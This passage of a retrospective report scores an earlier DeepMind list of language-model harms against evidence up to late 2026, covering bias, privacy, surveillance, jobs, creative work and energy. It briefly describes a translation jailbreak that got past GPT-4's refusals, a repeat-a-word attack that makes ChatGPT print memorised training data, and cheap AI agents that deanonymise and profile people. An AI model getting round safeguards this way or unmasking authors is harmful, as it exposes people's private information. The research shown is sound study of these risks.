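Cost was another source of inequality. Models split text into pieces called tokens, and developers usually charge by the token. The 2022 paper noted that the usual way of splitting text suited English better than languages with more complex word forms. When OpenAI introduced a new way of splitting text in 2024, one sample sentence in Gujarati went from 145 tokens to 33, while the English version went from 27 to 24. This reduced the Gujarati sentence from more than five times as many tokens as the English one to about 1.4 times as many.

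Safety training also worked less well outside English. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 refused almost all of a set of harmful requests in English. They then translated the requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu. For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to at least one translation.

### Assistants with a gender

The DeepMind list had a separate "observed" entry for assistants that reinforce stereotypes by presenting themselves as women. One study it cited found that all five voice assistants it examined in South Korea had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. The 2022 paper recommended neutral voices or a choice of many voices.

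General chatbots have mostly avoided female personas. ChatGPT does not present itself as a woman, and its voice mode offers several voices. The stereotype survives in companion products, where it can be a selling point. In July 2025, xAI introduced Ani, a flirtatious female cartoon character that users could talk to through Grok.

### Over-weighted or prevented?

A critic could argue that the forecasters gave this area too much weight, because chatbots rarely insult people, recent models often favour minority names, and few proven cases of discrimination involve language models. The critic could add that researchers put bias first because they already knew how to measure it, and that developers followed them while neglecting misuse.

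Alternatively, these warnings may have been self-defeating, because early attention prevented much of the harm. For toxic language, there is evidence that training worked as a countermeasure and that failures occurred where it was missing. Llama 2 often produced abusive text before its chatbot training and almost never did afterwards, and GPT-4's safeguards failed in languages that its safety training had largely neglected.

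The lists may deserve only some of the credit. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it posted hate speech on Twitter, so companies already knew that an abusive chatbot was bad for business.

The evidence that developers prevented the predicted harm is weaker for hiring. We would expect the contrast between names and dialect if developers had corrected only the bias they tested for. But nobody has shown how biased the newer models would have been about names without correction. Researchers could find out by giving the same CVs to a model before and after its safety training. If a large bias against Black names disappeared with training, that would support prevention, but if the bias was already small before training, that would suggest the forecasters had overestimated the danger.

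Even that experiment would measure only what models recommend. To measure allocational harm, employers could use AI ranking for a random half of their vacancies and compare who got interviews. They would need to record applicants' race, sex and age separately, and let outsiders check the results.

### Verdict

These answers are editorial judgements.

| Question | Toxic language | Stereotypes and unfair decisions | Unequal performance |
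|---|---|---|---|
| Did Weidinger and colleagues name the harm? | Yes, in both versions. | Yes, in both versions. | Yes, in both versions. |
| How did they label it? | Observed. | Observed, though the evidence from language models was mostly about stereotypes. | Observed. |
| Had it occurred by December 2026? | Yes, but it had become rare in ordinary use. | Stereotypes, yes. Unfair decisions by language models are plausible but poorly documented. | Yes, though the gaps between major languages had narrowed. |
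| Did it come about in the predicted way? | Partly. Models repeated abusive text, but Grok's outburst followed a change in its instructions. | Partly. Dialect bias fits the forecast, while many tests with names found bias in the opposite direction. | Yes. |
| Was its weight right? | About right for 2021, because the attention probably helped to prevent the harm. | Uncertain. Researchers paid too little attention to real decisions, compared with offensive text. | About right. |

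## Privacy leaks, inference and surveillance

Weidinger and colleagues had evidence from language models for all four of their forecasts about bias and toxic language. On privacy, they had it for only one of three forecasts:

- Models would repeat personal data from their training text (observed).
- Models would correctly infer private facts about people, such as their religion or income, from what they write (anticipated).
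- Governments would use models to find critics and censor them (anticipated).

Many of the leaks that followed had another source, the stored conversations of chatbot users.

### How models memorise personal data

A model has memorised a passage from its training text if it can repeat that passage exactly. Suppose a web page lists someone's ten-digit phone number. A model that has never seen the number has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing it. If the model gives each correct digit a 95% probability after training, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of producing the whole number. Models can memorise copyrighted text in the same way.

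Researchers can find memorised passages by having a model generate a large amount of text, picking out strings to which it assigns surprisingly high probability, and checking whether those strings appear online or in the training text. Carlini and colleagues (2020) did this with GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They checked 1,800 passages selected this way and confirmed that GPT-2 had memorised 604, including 16 with private individuals' contact details.

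Carlini and colleagues called their attacks "not particularly severe" because GPT-2's training text was public. But GPT-2 reproduced material that had since disappeared from the internet, so taking down a web page does not remove its contents from a model.

Language models could still leak memorised training data after they were trained as chatbots. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word over and over could make it print memorised text, some of it containing personal information.

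### Have these leaks hurt anyone?

The clearest case predates both versions of the list. In December 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot trained on private messages that people had given to another of the company's apps. The chatbot disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers. Users sued, and a regulator fined Scatter Lab for using their data without proper consent.

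Comparable cases involving a major chatbot are hard to find. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that researchers have overstated the threat from models repeating training text exactly, especially text that a model saw fewer than four times in training. GPT-2 did memorise a string that appeared in only one training document, but a single document can repeat a string many times. A stalker looking for a particular person's address would also usually find it more quickly and reliably with a search engine.

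Precautions probably prevented some leaks. Google researchers found in 2021 that removing duplicate passages from the training text made models produce memorised text about ten times less often. The chatbot Lee Luda exposed personal details after its developer trained it on private messages without removing them. ChatGPT still leaked memorised text in 2023, but no large group of victims has come to light, which suggests that the danger to individuals was limited even where precautions were incomplete.

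### Leaks of what users typed

Employees disclosed company secrets by pasting them into chatbots. In 2023, South Korean media reported that Samsung staff had entered confidential source code and a record of a meeting into ChatGPT within weeks of getting permission to use it. Samsung then banned such tools on company devices. It had lost control of the information, although nobody has shown that a competitor got it.

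Other people published their conversations without realising it. ChatGPT users could create a link to a conversation and tick a box that let search engines find it. In July 2025 *Fast Company* found about 4,500 of these conversations through Google, some about mental health or relationships, and OpenAI removed the option. *Forbes* then reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, and that users had received no warning that sharing a link would make a conversation searchable.

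Some leaks were ordinary security failures. In March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The database held more than a million lines of records, including chat histories.

Courts can also override a user's choice to delete a conversation. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. That requirement ended in September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Another judge upheld this order in January 2026.

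Neither version of the DeepMind list names any of these routes. The 2021 report did predict that people would confide in chatbots and that companies might exploit what they learned. In December 2025, Meta began doing something similar by using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which ads to show them. But the forecast covered only companies misusing private information, not losing it or having to hand it over.

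The forecasters may have been reasonable to leave break-ins and court orders off a list of language model risks, since email providers face both too. But anyone who expected people to confide in chatbots should also have worried about the security of the resulting records.

### Inferring traits from ordinary comments

In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues wrote that systems for inferring private traits "may never be accurate", but that some researchers expected high accuracy soon. The first strong demonstration of accurate inference with language models came in 2023.

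For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles. They read the comments and recorded eight traits where they could, including age, income, location and relationship status. Then they had nine language models guess these traits from the comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers.

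In one example, a user complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly placed the user in Melbourne, where drivers often make this manoeuvre. Standard anonymisation software removes names and places but leaves local expressions, so it did not prevent such guesses.

The 85% figure does not apply to everyone who posts online, because the researchers tested the models only on facts that a careful reader could work out. They could assign only 1,184 of the 4,160 possible traits and had no independent way to confirm most of those. The study shows that models can do this work almost as well as people and far more cheaply, which makes it practical on a large scale.

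### Naming anonymous authors

Later studies asked models to identify the writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user.

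People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are probably easier to find than people who want to stay hidden. Another test used real anonymous material, Anthropic's published, partly redacted interviews with scientists. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine, though the researchers could not fully verify the matches. The result is a reason to doubt that removing names from the 20 million ChatGPT conversations makes them anonymous.

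An attacker also has to know when to trust an answer, because many people have no matching profile to find. Let m be the share of targets who have a match and t the share of those whom the attacker identifies correctly. Let w be the share of them whom the attacker misidentifies, and f the share of people without a match for whom the attacker names somebody anyway. The share of named people who are the right ones is

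m × t / [m × t + m × w + (1 − m) × f]

Suppose an attack correctly names 50% of the targets who have a match, names the wrong person for 2% of them, and names someone for 1% of the targets who have no match. If every target has a match, 96% of the names are right. If only one target in 100 has a match, 33% are right, which is about two wrong names for every right one. Attackers can reduce these errors by guessing only when they are very confident. In one test, Lermen and colleagues estimated that a cautious attack would still find about 9% of the real matches, with 90% of its answers right, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

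By November 2026 the best models could often identify who wrote a text without a web search. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference. It also gave the usernames behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

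The results depended heavily on how well the model knew the writer. Before showing it any text, Desai and colleagues had the model rate its familiarity with each Reddit username, then ran the test five times:

| Familiarity with the user | Comments | Correct in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rating | 96 | 92.7% |
| None | 281 | 0.4% |

Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) describes the same pattern in an informal test from April. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished 150-word passages, but could not identify people who had never published under their own names. Piper wrote in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that the model even recognised work from high school.

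These findings blur the distinction Weidinger and colleagues drew in 2021 between leaking and inferring private information. They attributed leaks to a model's stored training data and inference to how people apply the model, and suggested different remedies. The conference never published its reviewers' names, so Claude could not have memorised who wrote each review. But the people it could recognise were mainly those whose other writing it had probably seen in training. Neither removing addresses and phone numbers from the training text nor deleting old posts after training would prevent such recognition.

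### From a name to a profile

An attacker who knows a person's name can use an AI agent to collect more information about them. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with little more than a person's name and employer or university. It assembled profiles from public sources with over 90% factual accuracy, in under ten minutes and for less than $3 each. Together with the agent that Lermen and colleagues tested, this suggests that an attacker might be able to go from an anonymous account to a detailed profile for less than $10.

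There is less evidence of harm outside experiments. Chen and colleagues analysed 2,159 comments on a social media post about AI search tools that had gathered students' personal information. People complained of distress and of strangers publishing their details. The researchers also found AI search tools that still showed phone numbers and other information from deleted posts. These complaints show that the problem has affected real people, but they don't establish how many.

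### Surveillance and censorship

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues observed that mass surveillance used to require millions of people to read messages. A language model can learn to recognise a type of text from a few examples, so it could flag political dissent much more cheaply. In their invented example, a user asks a model to mark any passage that criticises the government.

A leaked dataset closely matches this example. In March 2025 *TechCrunch* reported that someone had left 133,000 pieces of text on an unsecured server. The text belonged to a system that used a language model to flag material sensitive to the Chinese government, such as complaints about corrupt police. *TechCrunch* could not find out who had built the system.

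OpenAI has found people in China using ChatGPT to plan such systems. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts linked to an apparent surveillance operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), from October, describes two more cases:

- One user wanted promotional material and project plans for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, Reddit and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. The user said the client was a government.
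- Another, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a system to compare travel bookings with police records. It would warn of journeys by "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government had used either tool.

A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations." According to the reports, police teams used AI for monitoring and profiling, and teams in one province had tried the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers. OpenAI could not verify this, but it did find traces of other tactics described in the reports. For example, the user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted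 his account, although OpenAI could not confirm why.

In March 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations, so that officers could ask it questions about people under surveillance. It was unclear whether the unit had started using the model.

Governments can also censor the models themselves. Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In a 2026 study, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. Users may find inaccurate answers harder to notice than refusals. Weidinger and colleagues had noted that censored web pages could affect models trained on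 them, but did not predict that a government would require developers to control their models' answers.

Nobody has shown how many more critics governments have found or silenced because of language models. China already had an enormous censorship system before chatbots, and police forces seldom publish their methods. As with propaganda, OpenAI can report only on the users it catches. There is good evidence that officials want these tools and fair evidence that some use them, but the evidence on how much difference they make is poor.

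### Which forecast got too much attention?

The 2022 paper discussed evidence and remedies for memorised data, but gave inference one paragraph and surveillance three sentences. A developer who followed these priorities would have concentrated on cleaning the training text. This was worthwhile but would not have protected users whose conversations appeared on Google, or forum members whom a model could identify from their writing. Memorisation, like bias, could already be measured in 2021, but inference became a serious threat only as models improved.

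### Verdict

These answers are editorial judgements.

| Question | Memorised personal data | Inference of private facts | Surveillance and censorship | Exposed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Weidinger and colleagues name the harm? | Yes, in both versions. | Yes, in both versions, though not the naming of anonymous authors. | Yes, in both versions. | No. They foresaw that people would confide in chatbots, but missed these leaks. |
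| How did they label it? | Observed. | Anticipated. | Anticipated. | No label. |
| Had it occurred by December 2026? | Yes, but few identifiable victims are known. | Yes, though most of the evidence comes from experiments. | Probably, though governments' use is hard to confirm. | Yes, repeatedly. |
| Did it come about in the predicted way? | Yes. | Partly. Identifying authors depends on a mixture of inference and memory. | Partly. Systems that flag dissent fit the forecast, but censorship of the models' own answers was not in it. | Not applicable. |
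| Was its weight right? | Over-weighted. | Under-weighted. | Probably under-weighted. | Not applicable, since they gave it no weight. |

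## Jobs, creative work and energy use

Lost work and rising electricity demand build up too slowly for incident databases to record them well. Payroll data, court rulings and electricity statistics capture more of these harms, but they seldom show what share of a change is due to language models. Weidinger and colleagues predicted in 2022 that commercial and social factors would make the models' own effect hard to isolate.

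### What the forecast said about jobs

Weidinger and colleagues thought companies would automate some paid tasks, such as answering customers' questions. Based partly on the effects of industrial robots, they expected some people to lose their jobs but thought widespread unemployment unlikely in the short to medium term.

The forecasters worried more about inequality. They thought language models might create only a few well-paid "frontier" jobs, such as developing the technology, and many badly paid "last-mile" jobs, such as moderating a model's output. People working alongside the models might also find their work faster, duller and more tightly controlled.

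The 2021 report cited official US projections that customer service jobs would decline by 2029, while translator jobs would grow rapidly. Because these projections have numbers and dates, they are closer to forecasts that can be checked than almost anything else in the report.

### Unemployment stayed low

The US unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026 because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The job market was therefore weaker than the unemployment rate suggests, but this is far from mass unemployment.

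Other forecasters have been much bolder. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so he could still be right. The 2021 forecast has held up so far, although its "short to medium term" has no clear end.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

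An occupation is "exposed" to AI if a model could do or speed up many of its tasks. The best-known evidence that AI has hurt workers in such occupations comes from the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In less exposed occupations, employment of the same age group grew by about 10%. Dividing one by the other gives the gap in their title:

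1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19, or 19%

More than 40% of the 19% gap comes from growth elsewhere, and most of the adjustment seems to have come from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. This means 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025. An earlier version of the study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), reported a 16% relative decline, but that figure is adjusted for changes at each firm, so it is not comparable with the 15% and 19% figures.

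Several details are consistent with AI having an effect. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. Young workers did worst in jobs that rely on knowledge people can learn from textbooks, which is also what language models learn best. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so high rates alone do not explain it.

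Brynjolfsson and colleagues nonetheless say they can't tell how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

### Why Denmark found no effect

Exposure measures only what AI could do in an occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found out who was using it. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared changes over time:

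effect = change among chatbot users − change among similar non-users

If users' earnings rose by 5% and non-users' by 4%, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. The actual estimates were close to zero for both earnings and hours, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day. The study's first version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also found minimal economic effects.

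Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut young workers no more than other workplaces did. This is the strongest reason to doubt that AI caused the American gap, since we would expect the largest losses at the firms using it.

However, the Danish method can't detect harm that falls equally on chatbot users and non-users. If businesses start writing their own advertisements with ChatGPT, for example, marketing agencies lose work whether or not the agencies use chatbots themselves. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before coding agents came into wide use.

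More recent evidence is mixed. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites similar declines for young workers in Sweden but calls the evidence contested.

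Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. They compared it with earlier summers because unemployment among new graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer. They found no spike compared with the previous four years, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

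This does not contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a hotel instead is employed, but not in an exposed occupation. Together, the studies make it likely that young people are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, but they don't establish how much of that difficulty is due to AI.

The inequality seen so far is between younger and older workers, rather than between frontier and last-mile jobs as forecast, and it has shown up more in employment than in base pay. The Danish survey gives mixed evidence on the quality of work. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, some of which involved checking AI output, as Weidinger and colleagues had predicted. But users also reported benefits, including greater job satisfaction. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for people who moved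 to a new occupation after adopting chatbots than for other workers, although the people who moved may already have been unusually ambitious.

### What happened to translators

The official US job projection for translators looks much worse now than it did in 2021. It also covers interpreters, who work with speech or sign language rather than text.

| Year | Jobs for translators and interpreters | Official growth forecast for the next ten years |
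|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77,400 | 20% |
| 2023 | 78,300 | 2% |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 2% |

The 2019 figures come from The NAJIT Observer's *A Look at Data on Changes in our Profession* (2021), a post for court interpreters and translators that called the outlook "incredibly positive". The later figures come from the trade publication Slator and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. Steady growth towards the 2029 projection would have produced about 86,500 jobs by 2025. The actual number was about 15% lower than that, and was also lower than in 2019.

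The typical translator's salary also lagged behind inflation, rising by 16% between 2019 and 2025 while American consumer prices rose by about a quarter. The salary figures exclude self-employed translators, who are probably the easiest for clients to replace.

Language models are only part of the reason translators have lost work. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) describes research finding that translator employment declined in parts of the United States where more people used the Google Translate app, which came out long before ChatGPT. The combined count also doesn't separate translators from interpreters, whose work is harder to automate. If employment has fallen less among interpreters, it has fallen more among translators than the total suggests.

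The projection was right that customer service employment would fall. It fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* projects a 5% decline over the decade to 2035, which looks cautious given a fall of nearly that size in one year. It attributes the expected decline to automation in general, including self-service websites and mobile apps.

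The government made the mistaken projection about translators, but the 2021 report used it to illustrate how effects might vary between occupations. The projection was based partly on the assumption that automatic translation would remain limited. The accuracy of a technology forecast depends on its assumptions about how fast the technology will improve, and official employment projections mostly extend past trends.

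### Copies in training, substitutes in the market

Weidinger and colleagues predicted a harm to creative work that copyright law might not prevent. Copyright protects the words of a novel but not its ideas or style, so a model could produce a work different enough from the original to be legal but similar enough that people would buy it instead. They compared this with "patent-busting", where a company gets around a patent with a slightly different product. They also noted in 2021 that cheap substitutes could benefit the public.

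A developer has to copy a book before training a model on it, and in the best-known lawsuits, authors sued over those copies rather than over imitations of their work. This may partly reflect the gap in the law that the forecasters had described, because an author who loses sales to a legal imitation can sue only over the copying that made it possible.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library, and Alsup ruled that this was not fair use. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The payment was for piracy, so its size doesn't measure how many readers bought AI-written books instead of human-written ones.

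Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, but he also considered the kind of harm that was forecast in 2021. One test of fair use is whether the copying damages the market for the original work. Chhabria thought a model could do this by flooding the market with competing books, even if none of them copied the plaintiffs' words. The plaintiffs lost largely because they presented no meaningful evidence that this was happening. Alsup had rejected the same argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create more competition for authors.

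Other cases concern what models produce. In October 2025 a New York judge allowed authors to pursue a claim that ChatGPT's summaries of their novels were too close to the originals. The next month a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. Weidinger and colleagues had treated word-for-word copying separately from substitution. They did not discuss whether copying books for training was legal, but their lists of harms mostly excluded those from training, so the omission is hard to count as a failed forecast.

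### Freelance writers' income

There is some evidence of the market harm that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* failed to show, though it concerns freelance work more than novels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by a large group of experts, describes a study of an online job platform. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. The larger fall in earnings suggests that the remaining jobs were smaller or paid less. Another study found a sharp fall in demand for freelance writing and translation, and a 24% rise in demand for machine learning programming.

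A 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, found that 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators had lost work to generative AI. About 800 members answered. Those who had lost work had more reason to reply, so the true shares may be lower.

These findings support the direction of the forecast for routine commercial writing. They don't establish the size of the effect, because the platform study covers only a few months and freelancers may have found clients elsewhere. They also don't show that readers have abandoned human novelists.

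### Floods of unwanted text

In February 2023 the American science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting stories. It had received about 500 machine-written submissions that month, alongside about 700 genuine ones. Its editor, Neil Clarke, blamed people who promoted ChatGPT as an easy way to make money. The magazine reopened the following month.

The stories were bad, and Clarke had little trouble recognising them. They did harm because people could produce them with very little effort using a language model, but editors still had to spend time reading them. At five minutes each, 500 worthless stories take an editor more than 40 hours. Magazines can protect themselves by considering only writers they know, but this shuts out beginners.

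The forecast was about text good enough to replace human work, but *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions because it received so much unwanted AI-written text. The closest prediction in the 2021 report was that fake comments, which it classed as disinformation, would flood public consultations. Other institutions have since had the same problem. In 2023, Amazon limited authors to self-publishing three books a day. In January 2026, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after receiving too many false ones written with AI.

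AI-generated work can be plentiful and still attract little of the audience. The music service Deezer said in November 2025 that 34% of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, but that these accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, much of it fraudulent. The forecast was about text, so music is a marginal case, but the figures are a reason not to measure lost income by the volume of AI output.

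### A famous overestimate

Public concern about AI's energy use first focused on training. Bender and colleagues cited a 2019 estimate by Strubell and colleagues that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes.

The procedure was a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out thousands of designs for a model to find a good one. Google had run the search without publishing its energy use, so Strubell and colleagues had to infer it. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the company's own records to correct the estimate to 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that Google tested every design at full size, but it had used small versions. This difference alone made their estimate nearly 19 times too high. They had also assumed ordinary chips and an average data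 centre, which accounted for the remaining factor of almost five.

Many news stories also wrongly presented the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training a typical model. The figure was for a kind of search that developers rarely run, and Strubell and colleagues had estimated that training BERT emitted well under one tonne.

The correction was right about the search, but it became less reassuring as models grew, because within a year or so ordinary training runs had produced more carbon dioxide than the mistaken estimate. Weidinger and colleagues reported 552 tonnes for training GPT-3 and 380 tonnes for Gopher. The Gopher figure is equal to the emissions from about 300 passengers flying from London to New York and back.

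### Does running models use more energy than training them?

Weidinger and colleagues expected that once enough people used language models, running them would take more energy than training them. Their evidence was thin for a risk they labelled "observed". Amazon and Nvidia had said that running models accounted for 80–90% or more of machine learning work, but that figure covered all kinds of models, not just language models.

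Companies have since published figures for the energy used to answer a single prompt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, enough to run a ten-watt light bulb for two minutes. Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to Gemini, one thirty-third of the figure a year earlier. An influential 2023 estimate was about 3 watt-hours. Altman did not explain how OpenAI reached its figure, and Google's median does not reflect how much a few very demanding requests raise the average.

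ChatGPT was answering about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At 0.34 watt-hours each, that comes to

2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh = 850 megawatt-hours a day

Training GPT-3 took about 1,287 megawatt-hours, which ChatGPT would have used in a day and a half of answering questions. Even if a newer model took 40 times as much energy to train, answering questions would use more than that in about two months.

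The forecast is therefore right if "training" means the final run that produces a model. But developers also run many experiments and train models they never release. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Energy use is closely related to spending, though not the same, so if "training" includes all of this development work, OpenAI probably used more energy on training than on running its models that year. The balance may have shifted since, because more people now use AI and an agent working for hours generates far more text than a chatbot giving one short answer.

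### Data centres and their neighbours

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of global electricity use. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. The agency named AI as the main reason for the growth, but the totals also include email, video and everything else data centres do.

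Weidinger and colleagues also warned of Jevons' paradox, in which making a technology more efficient increases total resource use because people use the technology so much more. Data centres' energy demand kept rising even as the energy needed for a typical Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which supports the warning. Weidinger and colleagues gave no figure for total demand and noted that specific forecasts were missing, so only the direction of their prediction can be checked.

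The forecasters had also warned that cooling data centres would use fresh water. Google put the water used for its median prompt at 0.26 millilitres, about five drops. In 2023, other researchers had estimated 10 to 50 millilitres for an answer from GPT-3. Much of the difference arises because Google left out the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, and that generating their electricity took about 12 times as much.

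Data centres' direct water use is only around 0.1% of what American public water systems supply, but it is concentrated in a few places. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. That was the year of DeepMind's first list and well before ChatGPT, so chatbots had little to do with it. The example still shows that data centres can use a large share of a town's water even when their national share is small.

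By 2026 local opposition to data centres had become a political force. On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC had counted 41 such measures in ten states, to restrict construction in various ways. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

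These votes are good evidence of opposition but weaker evidence of harm, because towns where people already objected were more likely to hold a vote, and many residents were voting on unbuilt projects. Some of the worries do have a basis. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, attributed $9.3 billion of extra costs for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines to power a data centre near neighbourhoods that already had polluted air.

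Weidinger and colleagues wrote mostly about carbon emissions and effects on ecosystems. They did not mention household electricity bills, which have done more to turn voters against data centres than the centres' small share of global emissions has.

### Verdict

These answers are editorial judgements. The last row adds a question to the usual five, because the direction of a slow harm may be clear long before anyone can measure its size.

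| Question | Jobs | Creative work | Energy and water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Weidinger and colleagues name the harm? | Yes, in both versions. | Yes for legal substitutes, in both versions. They missed floods of submissions. Copying for training was arguably out of scope. | Yes, in both versions, but not higher electricity bills. |
| How did they label it? | Anticipated. | Anticipated. | Observed, with little evidence about running language models. |
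| Had it occurred by December 2026? | Probably, for some translators and young workers. There was no mass unemployment. | Yes for some freelancers, and for editors who had to deal with the floods. | Yes, though data centres also do much besides AI. |
| Did it come about in the predicted way? | Partly. The clearest gap is between younger and older workers. | Partly. The main lawsuits concerned copying for training, and much of the flood was too poor to replace anyone. | Largely. Use outgrew efficiency, but the strongest opposition was local. |
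| Was its weight right? | About right so far. | Somewhat under-weighted. | About right for global effects, under-weighted for local ones. |
| Can the forecast be scored yet? | Direction only for low unemployment. Neither direction nor size for inequality. | Direction only, for freelance writing and translation. | Direction only, since they predicted no amount. |

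## Which harms were misjudged and which forecasting methods worked

The eight case sections reached verdicts on 19 harms, which this table shortens. They remain editorial judgements.

| Harm | Named? | Label in 2021 | Occurred by December 2026? | In the predicted way? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Yes | Observed | Yes | Partly | About right |
| Disinformation | Yes | Anticipated (observed in 2022) | Yes, with no proven large effect | Partly | Somewhat too high |
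| Fraud and impersonation | Yes, by text | Anticipated | Yes | Largely, for text | Too low |
| Fake sexual images | Out of scope | None | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Exam cheating | Yes | Anticipated | Yes | Yes | Far too low |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Anticipated | Yes | Partly | Too low |
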